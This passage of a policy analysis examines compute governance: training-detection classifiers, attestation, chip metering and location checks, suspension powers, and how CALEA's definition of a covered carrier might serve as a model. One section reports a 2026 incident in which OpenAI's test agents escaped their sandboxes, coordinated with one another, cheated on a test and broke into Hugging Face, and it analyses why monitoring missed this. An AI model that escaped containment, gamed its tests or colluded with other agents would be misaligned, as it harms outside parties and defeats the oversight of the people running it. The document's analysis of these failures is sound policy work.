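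The crudest classifier uses only the customer's order. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on a very fast internal network is more likely than others to be planning a large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats the scale and configuration of hardware as useful evidence. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers then ask such customers what they intend to run, compare the answer with an automatic classification based on the cluster's measurements, and investigate if the classification is uncertain. They cited earlier research in which a classifier identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy. They warned that a 5% error rate could still be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

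Three studies from 2026 tested the narrower question of whether a machine is training a model.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) classifies workloads using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, sampled once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were tasks such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. From 30 seconds of readings, the classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, in a sample that included deliberately disguised training. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. On chip models absent from its training data, it was at least 99% accurate for undisguised workloads.

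A second experiment used a sensor outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models it had not been trained on. The parameter update was the easiest part of training to recognize because the chip's power draw drops briefly while it happens. However, the inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the word-by-word generation of answers, which is a large part of what a real chatbot does.

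*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for training in the power draw of a whole facility, since neither a provider nor an inspector is likely to put a probe on every chip. The method searches for the once-a-second cycle of computing and communicating, and tracks changes in its speed. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms on 1% of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to sample at least twice a second, and at one sample per second detection fell to 33%. These results all come from simulations. The simulated training was based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real data center.

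Their method also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, so servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of stored requests, might trigger it. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at a 1% false-alarm rate, an inspector who acted on the result for each period would get about three false alarms a day at a single facility. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days by accumulating evidence over time.

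Rahman and Tajdari's error rate raises the same problem for a provider with many customers. Suppose customers have declared 1,010 large workloads as inference, and 10 of them are really training. At the reported rates, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 31 of the other 1,000, so roughly three out of four flags would be wrong. Monitoring a job for weeks would average out random errors, but not errors that recur because a harmless workload resembles training. A provider can also raise the threshold for flagging a job, but it will then miss more training.

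CALEA did not require carriers to make judgments of this kind, since a telephone switch records which number a subscriber dialed. A classifier produces a probability, so a law that borrowed CALEA's structure would be safer if it treated a flag as a reason to ask the customer for an explanation rather than as a fact about the customer.

All three groups also tested disguised training. Most disguises either failed or made training much less efficient, though detection fell considerably in the hardest cases. A bigger uncertainty is whether these results hold at scale, because nobody has yet published a test on a frontier-scale cluster in commercial use. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one, while frontier training uses tens of thousands. Larger runs may be easier to recognize, because the traffic between chips is an extra clue and the pauses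 for communication make the power cycle more pronounced.

Even a perfect classifier would establish only that training was taking place. Training a model to answer billing questions and training one to write malware might produce very similar readings. Checking the training data or safety test results would require access to the customer's code and data, or confidential computing, which could let the customer prove such facts without exposing everything else.

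### Where compute totals mislead

Customers often have ordinary commercial reasons to use several providers. If a developer splits its work between two of them, each provider's total is correct, but neither total shows all the compute the developer used. Heim and colleagues recommend standardized reports so that an authority can combine them. They also suggest recording the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that occupies a cluster large enough for frontier training would then attract attention before its total at any one provider became large. Egan and Heim add that providers would need guidance on how much they may tell each other without breaking antitrust law.

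Combining records can also produce the opposite error, in which many small users look like one large one. A reseller with hundreds of small clients may look like a frontier developer in its supplier's records, and a university's total may come from dozens of unrelated research groups. Classifying workloads helps somewhat, because many small jobs look different from one large job, but an authority with only the totals could not tell them apart.

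Changes in how developers build and use models are a more lasting problem. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the successful ones. Generating the attempts is computationally the same as inference and can take up much of the total compute, so a classifier may label part of training as inference. A rule based on training compute would have to specify whether to count the compute used for those attempts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

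Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing the best. Neither method adds to the model's training compute. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could use more compute when answering. The threshold rules the paper surveys, including the European Union's at 10^25 FLOP, count only training compute, so a model could stay well below a threshold and perform like one above it.

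Adding inference to the total would not solve this, because a harmless chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could use more compute in a year than a dangerous model needed for its training. For inference, the total mostly measures how many copies of a model are running and how fast. If an authority already knows that a model is dangerous, the total helps show how widely the danger has spread, but it is poor evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

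## Capabilities that would have to be built

Confidential computing could in principle let a customer prove which data it trained a model on, or that it ran a required safety test, without showing the provider its code or data. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, this needed further research. Chip makers now sell much of the underlying technology, but the applications a regulator would want are mostly prototypes or designs on paper.

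### Proving what a workload did

On an ordinary rented machine, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can in principle read its memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the machine whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys the provider's software never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell chips the protection extends from the main processor to the AI chips and the links between them.

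A TEE would hide a workload from a regulator as well as from the provider, but remote attestation lets an outsider check which software is running inside. As the machine starts, its security hardware computes a hash of the firmware and software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that is built into the chip and certified by the chip's maker. An outsider can then check the signature against the maker's certificates and compare the hash with the expected software's hash. An AI chip's signed report also contains a one-time random number, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

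This shows only which software started. To prove something about a model, the software itself has to carry out the check. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that does this for safety tests. They assumed that a developer would not hand over its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and that an auditor would not hand over the test questions, because the developer could train the model on the answers. Their method has six steps:

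1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. A protected machine starts from software that anyone can inspect. It generates a new encryption key, and its hardware signs a report containing the software's hash and the public half of the key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this machine can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
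4. The machine decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs another report, which ties the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to the score. The machine publishes it in a public log.
6. The regulator checks the signature and confirms that the test's hash matches the version it approved.

The regulator learns how a particular model scored on the approved test without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. A machine that later serves the model to the public can also compare hashes, so users can confirm that they are using the tested model.

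The prototype ran a small, openly available model on Amazon's protected machines, which had no AI chips. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on an AI chip. The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary one, mostly because it lacked an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected AI chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. They also had to compress the model to fit the machine, which lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. A developer could probably afford such costs for an occasional test, but not for months of training.

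Proving which data went into a model is harder, because the evidence has to cover the whole training run. In one proposal, proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. A checker then repeats the training for some of those intervals and sees whether the results match. The checker needs the data to do this, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays a suggestion that both sides use a neutral computing cluster they both trust. The paper describes the technique as still needing research and development. Proving that a developer did not use a forbidden dataset is harder still. A list of hashes would reveal an exact copy of the dataset, but a developer could change every hash by changing one character in each file.

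The size of frontier training runs has been another obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected AI chips could not yet work together on one job. Blackwell's encrypted links allow this within a multi-chip system, but a regulator would need attestation to work across the thousands of machines in a frontier run.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip's maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, says a user has to assume that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys secure, and left no exploitable flaw in its security firmware. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in both AMD's and Intel's systems, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's protection inherits the assumptions of the processor beneath it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim mathematically without revealing anything else, would avoid relying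 on the hardware, but *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) says they require a prohibitive amount of computation by comparison.

Physical access is a greater problem for regulation than for ordinary cloud security. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks that extract secrets from TEEs by attaching a device to the machine's memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a proper fix requires new hardware, and that guarded data centers are better protected because outsiders cannot reach the machines. This reassures a customer who trusts the cloud company, but when an authority is checking a company that trains models in its own data center, the company guarding the machines also has a reason to tamper with them.

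Even when the signature is genuine, attestation will certify a misleading score if the test is poorly designed or the model deliberately does badly to hide a dangerous skill.

### Metering inside the chip

A provider can estimate a cloud customer's usage from the bill, so a meter in the chip would matter most for a company that owns its hardware. The chip would count its operations and periodically sign the count, along with its identity and a random number from an authority. The authority would verify the signatures and add up the counts from all of the company's chips. The company would disclose how much it had computed, but not its code or data.

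*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs, which differ mainly in how well they would resist the chip's owner.

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | New software would report the counts that NVIDIA's H100 already keeps | The counters are meant for debugging, not to resist tampering |
| Guarantee processor | A separate processor in a tamper-proof case monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip | It is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip |
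| Distributed security circuits | Thousands of small circuits each let part of the chip work only while a prepaid allowance of computation lasts | The circuits are spread across the chip with no single protective barrier |

The distributed design's 10,000 circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up only 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. But the paper cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. It also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began at the start of 2027, tamper-resistant meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and 2035.

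*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) asks who would act as the verifier and how companies could trust it with the results. It proposes limiting what a chip collects to critical information, such as whether training has passed a compute threshold or snapshots of the model's weights. Reporting that training has passed a threshold discloses little, but anyone who obtains a full set of weights can run the model, so a chip that reported snapshots would create a serious security risk.

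### Checking where a chip is

A cloud company normally knows where its machines are, but governments want independent evidence of their location because smugglers can move exported chips to countries where US rules forbid them.

The leading method measures how quickly a chip replies to a message. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and records the delay. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than:

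maximum distance in kilometers = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it is within 600 kilometers of that server. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometers away, would need at least 13 milliseconds. This timing check does not involve the customer's code or data, and replies to several servers can narrow down the chip's location.

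A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip on a slow connection could also take 20 milliseconds to reply. A practical system may therefore estimate distance from typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that an evader could fool such a system by using unusually fast private fiber to make a chip seem closer to a server than it is. An evader could also hide a chip's location by sending its replies along an indirect route, or take over a landmark server and falsify the measurements. The method cannot detect smuggling during shipping or storage, because a chip can reply only once it is installed and connected.

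The technique could still make physical inspections more reliable. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. A sticker is easier to copy than a signature from a working chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also treats network measurements as a complement to other checks.

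Location checks are much closer to deployment than tamper-resistant meters. Engineers have built a basic prototype on the H100, and The Standard reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a version (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). Customers could choose whether to install it, and NVIDIA denies that it is a "kill switch" (Outlook Business, *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*). In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described the technology as under development. They think a government could implement delay-based checks in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years and doubted that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware was secure enough.

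Cost estimates are inconsistent, but even the highest is small compared with chip makers' profits. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years, although both papers cite the same earlier analysis.

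The chip's manufacturer would have to do most of the engineering for both metering and location checks, so a law would need a counterpart to CALEA's section 106, which covers switch manufacturers. A law that applied only to compute providers could require them to enable a feature that NVIDIA had not built.

### Stopping a workload

Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms of service. A legal duty to stop work on demand would therefore need little new technology for the suspension itself, but providers would have difficulty knowing which work to stop.

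| What the provider stops | What it needs to know | Harm if it makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's access | Which accounts belong to the customer | Everything the customer runs goes down, including services unrelated to the demand |
| One job | Which job the demand refers to and which machines are running it | The customer loses work since the last saved copy, and its chips sit idle |
| A deployed model | Where every copy is running, including at other providers | People and businesses that rely on the model lose it without warning |

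At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 20,000 chips idle for a day would waste $960,000. A training job can usually resume from a saved copy, so the loss is mostly money and time. A deployed model, however, may be part of a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud checks, and the provider cannot tell this from its own records. The customer may not know either if it sells access to other software companies.

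Stopping a deployed model is also the hardest of these to do completely. A provider can see that a customer is running inference on certain machines, but not which model is loaded. Confidential computing is designed to hide even more from the provider, unless the customer has to attest to the model's hash. The provider could then compare that hash with the one in an official order. But even a few minutes of further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the order would miss modified copies. A developer with its own copy of the weights could also restart the model at another company or on its own chips.

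Heim and colleagues describe milder measures, such as reducing the customer's computing power while an investigation continues. They also suggest that a provider could refuse to start a very large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government. A mistaken refusal would delay the work but not interrupt anything already running, so this measure is a better candidate for an automatic rule.

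Provider suspension does not work against a company that controls its own data center and refuses to cooperate. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that need a periodically renewed digital license. In one version, a chip whose license expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, and expects many countries to object to giving anyone the power to disable chips remotely. These switches also stop a chip whatever it is doing, and a fault in the licensing system could halt many lawful workloads at once.

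### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs, to complete a task. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off and had placed them in sandboxes, which *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The agents got onto the internet through a shared internal service and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) reports that METR, a research organization that investigated the agents' behavior, found that about 1,200 had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined in.

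The technical report by OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, but staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI took the shared service offline, and testing resumed two days later |
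| July 11–13 | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and link its agents to the intrusion |
| July 23 | OpenAI had reportedly shut down all workloads using the main model's family |
| July 29 | OpenAI shut down one more version that it had missed |

What follows is inference from this timeline, not a finding by OpenAI or METR.

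Compute totals would have shown nothing unusual. OpenAI was a known company that routinely ran models, and a workload classifier would have labeled the agents' activity as inference. The chips were where they were supposed to be. A provider renting out the AI chips might not even have hosted the sandboxes, where the agents' commands took effect.

Attestation would probably have indicated that nothing was wrong. It could have confirmed that the sandboxes started with the approved software, but the agents escaped later by exploiting flaws in supporting software. A regulator who asked for proof that OpenAI was testing its model for dangerous skills could have received a valid signature during the attack. If OpenAI had used confidential computing for the sandboxes, the provider would have been less able to see what was happening inside them.

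Network records are more promising. If the provider had known a sandbox was not supposed to use the internet, any outside connection would have been a warning. But the agents went through a service that was allowed to download software, so the provider would also have needed a list of the sites the service normally contacted. Such records resemble CALEA's call-identifying information, except that the provider would have to monitor every customer rather than a single suspect.

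An official power to stop the workload would have come too late to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI's staff saw the June alert and decided not to stop the workload, and they had more information than a provider or regulator would have had. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and SecurityBrief US reports that Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies made contact.

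Faster tracing might have limited the agents' attacks on OpenAI's internal network, which continued until July 19. By the time the companies shared their findings on July 20, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server. If it had found that name earlier and had a quick way to reach the operator, OpenAI might have stopped the tests several days sooner. This would have required ordinary customer records and an emergency contact, not new chips.

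A provider ordered to intervene would also have struggled to choose a target. Stopping one job would have achieved little, because agents in separate test runs were sharing discoveries. Cutting off OpenAI entirely might have interrupted services that millions of people use. Stopping only the model responsible would have been the right aim, but OpenAI itself did not find every version of that model until July 29, and another of its models had also taken part in the attack.

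According to OpenAI, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. It is now spending more on monitoring agents' written reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. OpenAI has an interest in saying its existing tools can solve the problem, but this kind of monitoring does cover agents' behavior, which compute records do not show. An infrastructure provider could monitor agents this way only by reading its customers' data. A duty to monitor agents and be able to shut down every copy would therefore fit the company running them better than the company renting out the machines.

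## Which providers a mandate covers

Congress applied CALEA's capability mandate only to telecommunications carriers. Section 102(8) of the act defines these as companies that transmit or switch communications "as a common carrier for hire", meaning for the general public in return for payment, and includes mobile telephone companies. The FCC can add other providers of switching or transmission whose service is "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" if it finds that doing so is in the public interest.

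CALEA's definition of a carrier excludes a company "insofar as" it provides information services. Under section 103(b)(2), the capability requirements also do not apply to facilities that support private networks or that only connect one carrier to another.

Congress deliberately kept the scope narrow. U.S. Congress' *103d Congress Rept. 103-827*, the House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, explains that earlier drafts covered all providers of electronic communications services, which in effect meant every business and institution in the country. The committee considered that impractical and saw no law enforcement need for it. It chose common carriers because agencies had always served most of their surveillance orders on them. Owners of private networks and information services still had to cooperate with wiretap orders, but they did not have to design their systems to accommodate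 them.

The evidence before the committee also concerned telephones. In April 1994 the FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which technology had hindered surveillance. In 54 of them, cellular systems lacked the capacity for the taps, and in 33, agencies could not capture the dialed digits along with the audio. Most of the other categories of problem involved features such as call forwarding, speed dialing and voice mail. The FBI compiled this list itself after some people doubted that the problem existed, but Congress's audit agency also found that new technology was creating obstacles to surveillance.

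### Why cloud computing falls outside the act

Under the act, a company provides an information service if it offers a means of "storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications". This describes cloud computing well. A customer who rents AI chips sends training data to the provider over the internet. The provider's machines store and process the data, transforming it into a trained model that the customer retrieves. Congress also gave the example of a service that lets customers file information in a storage facility and retrieve it later.

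A compute provider would probably fall outside CALEA even without this exclusion, because it sells computation rather than carrying messages. Section 103(a) applies to equipment that lets a subscriber "originate, terminate, or direct communications". The chips in a cluster exchange data inside the provider's own facility, much as computers do on a private network. The clause on replacement services does not bring compute providers under CALEA either. People in 1994 used telephone lines to reach distant computers, but the local telephone company supplied only the line, not the computers.

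Because of the words "insofar as", a company can be a carrier for one part of its business and not for another. A cloud company that also sold internet access would have to make that service interceptable under the FCC's current reading, but would have no CALEA duties for its AI clusters.

### Broadband and internet calls

According to *Digital Surveillance* (Figliola, 2008), the FCC's 1999 definition of a carrier included cable operators and utilities that sold telecommunications to the public, as well as resellers, but not internet service providers. Customers were by then starting to replace dial-up connections with broadband, and some later replaced their telephone service with voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which carries calls as internet data.

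On March 10, 2004, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA covered broadband and VoIP. They complained that providers without intercept capabilities were already compromising investigations. The FCC took comments for a year and mostly agreed, relying on the replacement clause, which it had never used before. Its order, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), applied the clause in three steps.

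1. **Switching or transmission.** The FCC read "switching" to include internet routers, although the telephone switches of 1994 worked differently.
2. **Replacement of local telephone service.** The telephone network of 1994 carried calls and also gave people dial-up access to the internet. VoIP replaced the first function and broadband the second.
3. **The public interest.** The FCC reasoned that covering all competing providers would not distort competition, that new services had continued to grow while its proposal was pending, and that criminals should not be able to avoid surveillance by switching to broadband.

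The second step was the most contentious. The House committee had said the clause covered a provider that replaced local telephone service for "a substantial portion of the public within a state". The FCC asked instead whether a service replaced a significant part of what one subscriber used to get from the telephone company, so a service with few customers could qualify. The act's wording allows this reading because it refers to a portion of the service, not of the public.

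Because the act excludes information services, the FCC covered a broadband provider's transmission of data but not the email storage, web hosting or address lookup it might also offer. The FCC pointed out that the committee wanted the transmission of an email covered and its storage left out, but the committee's report also names internet service providers among the excluded companies. Web hosting matters most for compute because it is the nearest thing in the order to today's cloud business, and the FCC left it out even while expanding the act's coverage.

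The FCC first proposed to cover only "managed" VoIP services. Commenters convinced it that nobody could apply this distinction reliably, and even the Justice Department was open to another approach. The FCC settled on "interconnected" VoIP, which lets users both receive calls from the ordinary telephone network and place calls to it. A provider can easily tell whether its service does this. If it does, CALEA covers all of the service's calls, including those that don't use the telephone network. The definition left out services that only connected internet users with each other, and the FCC asked in a companion notice whether to cover those too.

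The order gave the newly covered companies 18 months to comply, and the FCC dealt with costs in a second order in 2006.

### American Council on Education v. FCC

Universities, libraries, civil liberties groups and the computer company Sun Microsystems challenged the order. Park's *Internet Wiretaps* reports an estimate from the time that compliance would cost universities $7 billion. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the order by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006).

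The challengers argued that the same service could not be an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and partly a telecommunications service under CALEA. The FCC had classified cable broadband as entirely an information service under the 1996 act, and the Supreme Court had upheld that classification in 2005. CALEA's definition of an information service is almost identical.

Judge Sentelle, writing for the majority, replied that the Supreme Court had not decided what broadband really was. It had only found the FCC's reading of the 1996 act reasonable. Courts at that time had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Sentelle found CALEA ambiguous and gave several reasons why the FCC could read it differently:

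- The 1996 act has no equivalent of the replacement clause, with which Congress expressly let the FCC expand CALEA's definition of a carrier.
- The words "insofar as" suggest that one service can have a covered part and an excluded part, whereas the 1996 act excludes information services as a whole.
- Congress wrote CALEA to help law enforcement, and the 1996 act to promote competition and reduce regulation.

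Sentelle added that the court could not reject a reasonable interpretation even in favor of a better one, so the decision does not establish that the FCC's reading was the best.

Judge Edwards dissented. He argued that an information service always reaches the customer through telecommunications, because Congress wrote "via telecommunications" into the definition. If the FCC could separate out the telecommunications part and regulate it, he reasoned, the exclusion for information services would no longer protect anything. Even email storage, the FCC's own example, would fall outside the exclusion once considered apart from transmission, because nobody would be offering it "via telecommunications", and the FCC might then regulate it too. Edwards wrote that the FCC "must lobby for a new statute" to cover broadband, but he had less difficulty with VoIP, which does the same job as a telephone.

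Edwards was right that the order left the exclusion with much less effect, but his email example goes too far. A company that only stores email would still have to qualify as a carrier before CALEA applied to it. The same is true of a compute provider, so even if a court adopted his argument about storage, it would have no obvious way to apply the act to cloud computing.

Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, agreed with the challengers. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* quotes his objection that the ruling stretched a law written for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006". His recollection twelve years later is weaker evidence of Congress's intent than the committee's report, but the two largely match.

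The universities also feared that the FCC would gradually extend the mandate to their entire campus networks. The FCC had excluded private networks but covered the facilities that connect them to the internet. The court refused to rule on something the FCC had not yet done. According to Park, the American Council on Education later concluded that most colleges were largely exempt.

### The attempt to cover messaging

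The FCC could not easily have used the same approach for messaging, because Congress had listed "electronic messaging services" among the information services. The FBI therefore needed a new law. *Obama Wants to Wiretap the Internet* (Rashid, 2010) cites a September 2010 New York Times report that the Obama administration was preparing a bill to require all internet-based communication services to be able to comply with wiretap orders. The administration expected to send the bill to Congress the following year.

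FBI Director Robert Mueller argued that the bureau's ability to carry out court-approved wiretaps was "going dark" as people moved to new services. Lake Tahoe News' *Overhaul of wiretap law could target Internet users* (2013) reports that the plan stalled because other agencies, including the Commerce Department, feared it would hold back innovation in Silicon Valley. Hunton & Williams' *Obama Administration Considering Electronic Surveillance Proposal to Address Going Dark Problem* describes how an interagency task force looked for a version that would neither hold back innovation nor create new security weaknesses.

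One FBI draft covered social networks, email, instant messaging and VoIP, but only services with more than a certain number of users, according to Tom's Guide's *FBI Wants Backdoors to Facebook, Twitter Immediately*. A user threshold does not depend on how a service works, so it would not have gone out of date as quickly as a reference to the telephone exchange. It would also have exempted start-ups until they reached it.

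Congress adopted none of this. A compilation of CALEA as in force in December 2018 lists no amendment after October 1996. EFF's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994* attributes the failure of the 2010 plan to public uproar. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigned against the plan, sued for the records that would justify it and received a few hundred documents out of thousands. The FBI may have had evidence, but the public saw far less of it than in 1994, when the committee published a breakdown of the 183 cases.

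Within twenty years, CALEA's definition had gone out of date for messaging, and the FCC had kept it current for broadband only by reading it in a way that its sponsor rejected. Both problems came from the definition's reference to local telephone service. The FCC could add services that resembled a telephone line, but not those that had made the telephone less important. One advantage of the narrow definition was that the FBI had to make its case to elected politicians before the mandate could cover a new industry, and it did not persuade them.

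### Three ways to define a compute provider

A compute law would need its own definition of a covered provider. Legislators could base it on what a company sells, what hardware it owns, or how much computing it sells. The examples and judgments below are illustrative.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal applied to sellers of infrastructure as a service. Companies already know whether they sell this service, but the definition has no size threshold, so it covers a small web host as well as Amazon.

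A mandate could cover the owner of any cluster above a threshold. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, used a similar definition for a separate reporting duty. It applied to anyone with a cluster in a single data center that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had a sufficiently fast internal network. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each. At 40% utilization, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

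Legislators could instead set the threshold in megawatts, which an inspector can check from outside the building. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts.

A law could cover any company that sells more than 10 million AI chip-hours a year. Companies could check their status from their invoices. This threshold would leave out small web hosts but include companies that have many medium-sized clusters and no single large one.

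All the numerical thresholds become less accurate as chips improve, though in different ways:

| Threshold | Effect of moving from a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second to one with 2.5 × 10^15 |
|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second | 40,000 chips reach the threshold instead of 100,000, so the law covers smaller clusters |
| 140 megawatts | If the newer chip needs 2 kilowatts, a cluster just under the threshold can perform nearly 1.75 × 10^20 operations per second instead of 10^20 |
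| 10 million chip-hours | A company just under the threshold can sell 2.5 times as much computation |

A regulator would therefore need the power to revise the number. Legislators could limit that power by stating what the threshold is for. They might direct the regulator to cover any cluster that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run within 90 days, which at 40% utilization means a peak of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second. The regulator could then update assumptions such as the utilization rate without deciding which industries the law should reach. If developers found ways to train equally dangerous models with less computing, legislators would still have to lower the 10^26 figure or let the regulator do so.

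### Five test cases

A hyperscaler is a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs very large data centers in many countries. A specialist AI cloud, such as CoreWeave, mainly rents out AI chips. The table applies each definition to these companies and to three harder cases.

| Case | Seller of IaaS | Owner of a large cluster | Seller of many chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Covered for what it rents out, but not for its own AI work | Covered for each cluster above the threshold | Covered for what it sells, but not for its own AI work |
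| Specialist AI cloud | Covered | Covered if it owns a large enough cluster | Covered if its sales are large enough |
| Reseller | Covered if its customers control the machines | Missed | Covered only if its sales are large enough |
| Laboratory with its own data center | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| US firm's data center abroad | Uncertain unless the law specifies its reach | Uncertain unless the law specifies its reach | Uncertain unless the law specifies its reach |

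Both definitions based on sales cover a hyperscaler such as Google when it rents chips to another developer, but not when it trains its own model on identical chips. A definition based on ownership covers both uses, but misses a customer's use of several smaller clusters. Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in one data center, so a company with two linked sites of 6 × 10^19 operations per second each would have stayed under its threshold. The law could treat linked sites under common control as a single cluster.

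The specialist cloud is the easiest case. The law should cover whoever operates the cluster rather than whoever owns the chips, since the operator has the records and can suspend a job. A cloud company may lease its chips, or hold them in a separate company that borrows money to buy them. The law should also count affiliated companies together, or a provider could divide its business into pieces below the threshold.

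A compute reseller owns no hardware, so a definition based on ownership misses it, yet it may be the only company that knows who the final customer is. The FCC faced a similar choice in 2005. It covered VoIP companies that owned no transmission lines, because they had information, such as call-forwarding details, that the broadband provider would probably lack. But it did not cover businesses, such as cafés, that bought broadband for their patrons to use. For those, the FCC relied on the business's broadband supplier. A compute reseller with large customers is more like the VoIP company.

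A chip-hours threshold covers big resellers, but a developer could evade it by splitting its purchases among smaller ones. For example, it could buy nine million chip-hours from each of eight resellers that stay below the 10 million threshold. The total of 72 million would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP run on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. If all eight resold capacity in the same cluster, its operator would be covered but would see only eight separate customers. The law could close this gap by requiring every reseller, whatever its total sales, to identify any customer who buys a large amount.

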